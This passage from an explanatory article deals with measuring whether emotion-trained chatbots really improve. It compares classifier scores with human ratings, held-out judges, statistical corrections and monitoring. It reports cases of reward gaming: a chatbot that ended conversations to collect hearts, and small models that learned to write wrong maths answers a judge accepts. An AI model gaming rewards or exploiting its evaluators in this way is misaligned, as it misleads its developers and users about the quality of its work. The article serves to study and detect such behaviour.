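| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At the lower weight, users reacted more warmly and helpfulness fell slightly. At the higher weight, the model had visibly begun to game the reward. It learned to end conversations because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant one. One user who typed gibberish kept getting goodbyes and good wishes. The 28% increase in hearts was also only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, while the helpfulness score was 16% lower.

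Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model without it, whereas selecting for joy had made BlenderBot seek information more often. A user has to continue the conversation to send a joyful next message, but can end it with a heart. Training on two apparent signs of a happy user can therefore change a chatbot's behaviour in opposite directions.

The Love reward also penalised some correct refusals and tended to conflict with safety. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but safety still got somewhat worse at both weights. They applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently didn't score the replies used to train the chatbot on the Love reward.

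Combining rewards didn't protect GPT-4o either, since OpenAI was already using several rewards when it added one based on users' votes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities.

Han and colleagues propose a stricter rule that counts the Love reward only if a reply is also very helpful. In the job letter example, "It's perfect!" would earn nothing for the joy it brings, while a kind correction could still earn more than a blunt one. They haven't tested this rule. It also requires a helpfulness model that can detect flattery, but the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored agreement above correction on about a third of the questions.

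## How evaluation reveals the gap

The classifier that labelled the Emotional Chatting Machine's training data detected the requested emotion in 77.3% of the chatbot's replies, while human annotators found it in 42.4%. The paper by Zhou and colleagues also reports both scores for a simpler chatbot trained on the same labels and a plain one trained without them.

| Chatbot | Classifier's score | People's score | Gap |
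|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no emotion labels | 17.9% | 15.2% | 2.7 |
| Simpler version with labels | 72.4% | 36.3% | 36.1 |
| Full system with labels | 77.3% | 42.4% | 34.9 |

The gap is about 35 points for both chatbots trained on the classifier's labels, and under 3 for the one that wasn't. This is consistent with the precision argument, which implies that a chatbot that copies wrongly labelled examples will match the classifier's labels but not people's judgements. The classifier agreed with people on 62.3% of its own test sentences, and the full system agreed with the classifier more often than that.

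The plain chatbot is a weak control, though. It gives much the same reply whichever emotion someone requests, so an evaluator that assigns each reply one of six categories will match the request about one time in six. Its low score with the classifier therefore doesn't show that the classifier labelled its replies correctly. A better control would have been replies written by people, scored by both the classifier and the annotators.

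### Whether the two scores cover the same replies

The annotators judged replies to 200 posts drawn at random from 1,000 test posts. The annotators' 42.4% is the average for five emotions, excluding the category "other". Zhou and colleagues don't specify which posts or categories the classifier's 77.3% covers, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

The mismatch can't explain most of the gap. If the classifier's score covers all six categories equally and every "other" reply counted as correct, the five emotions would still average (6 × 77.3 − 100) / 5, or 72.8%, 30 points above the human figure. Using only 200 posts adds a margin of error of at most about 7 points.

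Some of the gap may arise because the classifier must put every reply in a category, while an annotator could decide that a reply's emotion was too faint to count. The annotators agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.757), so carelessness is an unlikely cause, but they may have been stricter than the classifier rather than more accurate.

The human scores also varied widely by emotion. People saw the requested emotion in 70.0% of the full system's "happy" replies and 69.7% of its "like" replies, but in only 31.3% of the "sad" replies, 21.7% of the "angry" ones and 19.3% of the "disgusted" ones. A single average from the classifier doesn't show how rarely the chatbot managed to express anger.

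Still, the classifier ranked the three chatbots in the same order as the annotators did. It put the full system 4.9 points ahead of the simpler version, and the annotators put it 6.1 points ahead. A developer could have used the classifier to choose correctly between these chatbots, but a promise to customers, based on its scores, that the chatbot expresses the requested emotion three times in four would have been badly wrong.

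### VA-DPO and the held-out evaluator

VA-DPO, Kim's method for training a language model towards a target valence and arousal, is a more recent case, from August 2026. Kim's main result used the same scoring model as the training signal, so Kim rescored the outputs with a held-out model. The table shows the average distance from the target, where lower is better and valence and arousal each run from −1 to +1.

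| Method | Model used as reward | Held-out model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.138 | 0.163 |
| Instructions and four examples | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| Imitating sentences with known ratings | 0.131 | 0.150 |
| Preferences based on four broad categories | 0.107 | 0.120 |
| VA-DPO | 0.092 | 0.097 |

The distance fell by 40% on the held-out model and by 33% on the reward model. It would have fallen much less on the held-out model if the chatbot had mainly learned to exploit quirks of the reward model.

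Kim also repeated the training with the other scoring model as the reward, a test called a reward swap. The distance was 0.093 instead of 0.092, so the method doesn't depend on one particular scorer. A reward swap is most informative when a developer scores both chatbots with both models. A chatbot that scores well only with the model used to train it has probably learned that model's quirks.

Both checks are limited because the two scoring models share their training data, EmoBank, a collection of about 10,000 English sentences with human ratings of valence and arousal. If training on EmoBank makes a model associate strong feelings with blunt emotional words, both models will overrate replies that use such words. Some of VA-DPO's outputs do, such as "I was completely and utterly elated". The held-out model can't show whether a person would find that reply convincing or overdone.

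The earlier best-of-20 example, where half of the 2.64-unit rise in score was classifier error, illustrates how much shared errors can matter. A held-out classifier of the same accuracy but with independent errors would show only the true improvement of 1.32. If the two classifiers shared half of their error variance, the held-out one would show a rise of 1.98. If their errors were identical, it would show the full 2.64, leaving no gap between the two scores.

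Kim reports one check on outside data, a set of tweets with separate emotion labels. A randomly chosen positive tweet got a higher valence score than a randomly chosen negative one 97% of the time with one scoring model and 98% with the other. This is good evidence that the valence scores are informative outside EmoBank. But people wrote those tweets without aiming for a particular score, and the check doesn't cover arousal, which both the scorer and the chatbot handled less well.

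The clearest sign that training for emotion made replies worse came from a test of their general quality. In a blind comparison of replies to 120 prompts, Claude, a language model used as the judge, gave VA-DPO 3.11 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.68 for the model that only had instructions in its prompt. VA-DPO also scored lower for naturalness (3.16 against 3.52) and fluency (4.08 against 4.36). Even a fully independent emotion scorer can't detect this kind of damage, because a reply can have the right emotion and still be off the subject. A standard test of general knowledge didn't detect it either, as the model scored 68.2% both before and after training.

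VA-DPO had no human raters, so it remains unknown whether people would agree that the replies came closer to the requested emotion.

### Judges from other families

One way to reduce shared errors is to use evaluators that differ as much as possible. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's verdict on each marking criterion with the unanimous verdict of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Both mark the same replies against the same criteria, so a growing gap between them points to faults in the training judge. This comparison can't reveal faults in the criteria themselves, because if they reward reassurance that doesn't help, the panel will reward it too.

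A unanimous panel may also be stricter than a single judge from the start, so a developer should measure the gap before training and track how it changes.

The gap doesn't always grow. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) had a separate model revise 40 items six times in response to one judge's feedback, while another 20 went through general revision as a comparison. A judge from a different model family then rescored the results. The experiment found no moderate or large gain specific to the first judge, and ruled out one of 0.26 standard deviations or more. This was mild optimisation, since nobody trained the revising model to raise the score. The result suggests that rewriting a few replies in response to a judge is less risky than running thousands of training steps against it.

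Testing a reward model on a fixed set of examples before training does not replace these checks. Zhang and colleagues, the Echo-N1 team, found that accuracy on such a set was often not enough to predict how the reward model would behave once a chatbot was training against it.

### Blind ratings and stock patterns

In a blind rating, people judge replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. This stops them from favouring the new version because it is new, and they can judge qualities that an emotion scorer doesn't measure. Asking about emotion and content separately helps. The Emotional Chatting Machine's annotators scored the two separately, and only 27.2% of the full system's replies both expressed the requested emotion and got full marks for content.

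However, people who rate one reply at a time can miss a template that many replies share. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Three language models wrote some of the replies, and people with a background in psychology wrote the rest. Raters gave the models' replies average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies.

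The researchers then labelled each phrase in the replies with one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings or giving advice, and searched the sequences of tactics for a common pattern. One short pattern starts with an optional expression of feeling ("I'm so sorry to hear that"), alternates between paraphrasing and validation, may add some encouragement, and moves on to advice or information. It occurred in 88–92% of the models' replies and 61% of the human ones. A longer version occurred in 83–90% of the models' replies and covered 81–92% of the text in the replies it matched.

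Each of these replies may be good, but someone who talks to the chatbot every evening will probably notice that they all have the same structure. The study used ordinary language models that were not trained with an emotion classifier as a reward, so the pattern isn't evidence of a model exploiting such a reward. It does show how much repetition people can miss when they like what they read.

To check for stock patterns, evaluators need to examine many replies together. The simplest method is to count how often each opening or phrase occurs, in the starting model and in each copy saved during training. This count would have revealed the counselling chatbot's "Okay" habit. Kim used a broader measure, the share of distinct word sequences in the output. For three-word sequences, it fell only from 0.852 to 0.830, so VA-DPO's output had not collapsed into a few emotional clichés. But this measure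 would miss the pattern that Gueorguieva and colleagues found, because a chatbot can paraphrase, validate and advise in the same order every time while using different words.

### Live conversation

Some repetition appears only over several turns. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) looked for the same ten tactics in longer conversations, using a program trained on human-annotated sentences to identify them. Language models gave advice in 64–89% of their turns and asked questions in only 25–34%. The tactics they overused were also the ones they were most likely to repeat from one turn to the next. Advice may be welcome once, but a person who ignores it and keeps getting more will conclude that the chatbot isn't listening.

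A test with stored conversations can't show how the person would have reacted to the chatbot being tested, because the stored user was answering a different one. A simulated user does react, but if the same model plays the user in training and testing, as in RLVER, its mistakes in training carry over to the test. Having people talk to the chatbot and then rate it avoids both problems. In the 2020 MIT experiment, such ratings showed that the rewards had made the chatbots worse.

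Live conversations cost more than single ratings, and paid raters often have no real problem to discuss. To find out whether the advice worked, a developer would also have to ask the same people again some days later.

### Human ratings plotted against optimisation strength

A single human rating at the end of training shows whether the final chatbot is better than the original, but not whether an earlier version was better still. A human-gain curve plots the improvement in human ratings against the strength of optimisation, measured for example by the KL divergence or the n in best-of-n.

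Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the start of this curve before any optimisation takes place. They need a few hundred texts that at least two people have rated, along with the proxy's score for each. They then work out how the average human rating would change if texts with high proxy scores gradually became more common. For a small KL divergence d, the gain is approximately

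gain = A√d + Bd

A is √2 times the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings, multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratings. B measures how the gain curves as high-scoring texts come to dominate. With A = 1 and B = −0.5, for example, the forecast gain at d = 0.1 is 0.27, compared with 0.32 if only the correlation mattered. Two classifiers can therefore have the same correlation with human ratings and still differ in how useful they are to optimise.

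On human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, including one test with GPT-4o as the proxy, adding B reduced the forecast's average error by 6–34%. But the forecasts hold only for very gentle optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked them up to d = 0.1, while best-of-2 corresponds to about 0.19 and best-of-20 to about 2.05. They also trained a language model on a reward model's preferences. The gain, measured with a second reward model instead of people, was about half of what ideal optimisation would have given at the same KL.

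A developer can use the forecast to identify a classifier that is a poor target, but not to decide when to stop training. That decision requires a fair number of human ratings for each of several saved copies of the chatbot. If people mark 200 replies from each copy as pass or fail and about 42% pass, each copy's pass rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two copies has a margin of about 10. Detecting a drop of 5 percentage points would take at least 750 replies per copy. Using the same prompts for every copy reduces the number needed, because some prompts are harder than others for any chatbot.

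### Correcting the classifier with 200 human checks

A developer who can't afford to have people rate everything can have them rate a small random sample and use it to correct the classifier's total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out the general method, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to pass rates from automatic judges. In its basic form,

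corrected rate = classifier's pass rate − average of (classifier's verdict − human verdict)

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The pass rate comes from the large set of replies and the average from the small one.

Suppose the classifier passes 77% of 10,000 replies, and people then check 200 of them. The classifier passed 75 that people failed, and the reverse happened with 5. The human pass rate is therefore lower by (75 − 5) / 200, or 35 points, and the corrected rate is 77 − 35 = 42%.

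Chen and colleagues also give the variance of this estimate, which is

p(1 − p)/n + (D − g²)/m

Here p is the classifier's pass rate on n replies, g is the average difference on the m replies that people checked, and D is the share of those replies on which they disagreed with the classifier. In the example, the formula gives 0.77 × 0.23 / 10,000 + (0.40 − 0.35²) / 200, or about 0.0014. The square root is 0.037, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 7 points. The true rate is probably between 35% and 49%, far below the classifier's 77%.

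Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 human checks, so having the classifier score a million replies would barely reduce it. If the classifier also passed 77% of the checked replies, then people passed 84 of the 200, and the human checks alone give an estimate of 42% with a margin of 6.8 points. The corrected estimate has a margin of 7.3 points, which is slightly worse than ignoring the classifier. *PPI++* (2023) describes this problem and solves it by giving the classifier's scores less weight when they are inaccurate. In this example the best weight is about 0.4, which reduces the margin to 6.4 points.

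The correction helps more when the classifier is better. If the classifier were only 5 points too generous and disagreed with people on 9% of replies, the same 200 checks would give a margin of error of about 4 points. With a classifier as poor as the one in the example, the human sample is useful mainly for exposing the gap.

The sample must be random. If the developer picks replies that look interesting, or only those that the classifier passed, the average difference won't apply to the rest. Any mistakes the human checkers make will also carry over into the correction.

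### Why the correction expires

The 35-point figure applies to one classifier and one version of the chatbot. Another round of training changes the chatbot's replies, and the classifier may mislabel the new ones more often.

Experiments with mathematics can measure the size of the gap, because answers can be checked against a key. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school maths problems. The reward came from a language model judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. For the smallest model, trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

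Before training, the judge's figure was 24 points too high. Subtracting the same 24 points after training would give an estimate of 67%, but the true figure was 25%. The judge hadn't changed, but the share of the model's wrong answers it accepted rose from about 27% at first to 86% later in training, because the model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right.

Emotional support has no answer key, so a developer who made the same mistake there would have nothing to reveal it except people's judgement.

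Correcting one model's scores with a judge's error rates on another model can reverse a comparison between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models, one 4.8 points more accurate than the other, on biology questions. When error rates measured on only one model were used to correct both models' scores, the more accurate model appeared 22 points worse with one judge and 33 points worse with another. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the weaker model had written them. A judge's accuracy can differ in the same way between a chatbot's answers before and after training.

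Some researchers are more optimistic about reuse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that a correction based on the judge's error rates stays valid when the mix of replies changes, under an assumption it calls mild and realistic. Fiedler explains the assumption as being that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on which model wrote it. That may be reasonable for two unrelated chatbots, but it is much less so for a chatbot trained against the judge, because training favours the bad replies that the judge accepts.

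Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, corrected a cheap judge's scores using replies from one model, then tested the correction on four others that answered the same prompts. GPT-5 took the place of human raters. The correction worked for three of the models but left the score of the fourth, which had instructions to be unhelpful, 0.31 too high. They propose checking the correction on a small sample from each new model before reusing it. If it no longer fits, the developer must either measure a new one or make no claim about the model's absolute score.

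Such a check saves little for a chatbot in training. With errors like those in the worked example, 50 human checks would estimate the new difference only to within about 15 points, so a moderate change could go unnoticed. Checking 200 new replies after each round is safer and not very expensive. At the rates the EDOS project paid crowd workers, having three people label 200 dialogues would cost about $16 before fees, although careful judgements of emotional support would cost more.

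### Keeping the monitor out of training

Many developers will also want to use a classifier to monitor the chatbot after release, because people can't read every conversation. A sudden fall in the user sentiment score may indicate that an update has gone wrong, even if the classifier mislabels many individual messages. This works as long as the classifier's errors stay roughly constant, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the conversations.

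Using the same classifier as a reward breaks that condition, because the score then rises whether the chatbot improves or learns to exploit the classifier. In the maths experiment, a developer who had watched only the acceptance rate would have seen it climb from 57% to 91% and concluded that training was going well.

A classifier left out of the reward still becomes a target if a developer trains ten versions and releases the one with the best monitoring score, or rewrites the prompt until that score goes up. The effect is weaker than in training, and the experiment with six rounds of revision suggests that it can be small. But it grows with the number of versions, as in best-of-n sampling. Final decisions should therefore rest on human ratings or on another evaluator that the developer rarely uses.

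Using separate classifiers for training and monitoring has a drawback, because the best monitor would often make the best reward too. In the maths experiment, a stronger judge with 7 billion parameters was much harder to exploit. Its acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy was the same at the end as at the start. A developer with one good classifier and one mediocre one may be tempted to train on the good one, which may well produce a better chatbot. The developer then has to monitor with the mediocre one and compensate for its errors with more frequent human checks.
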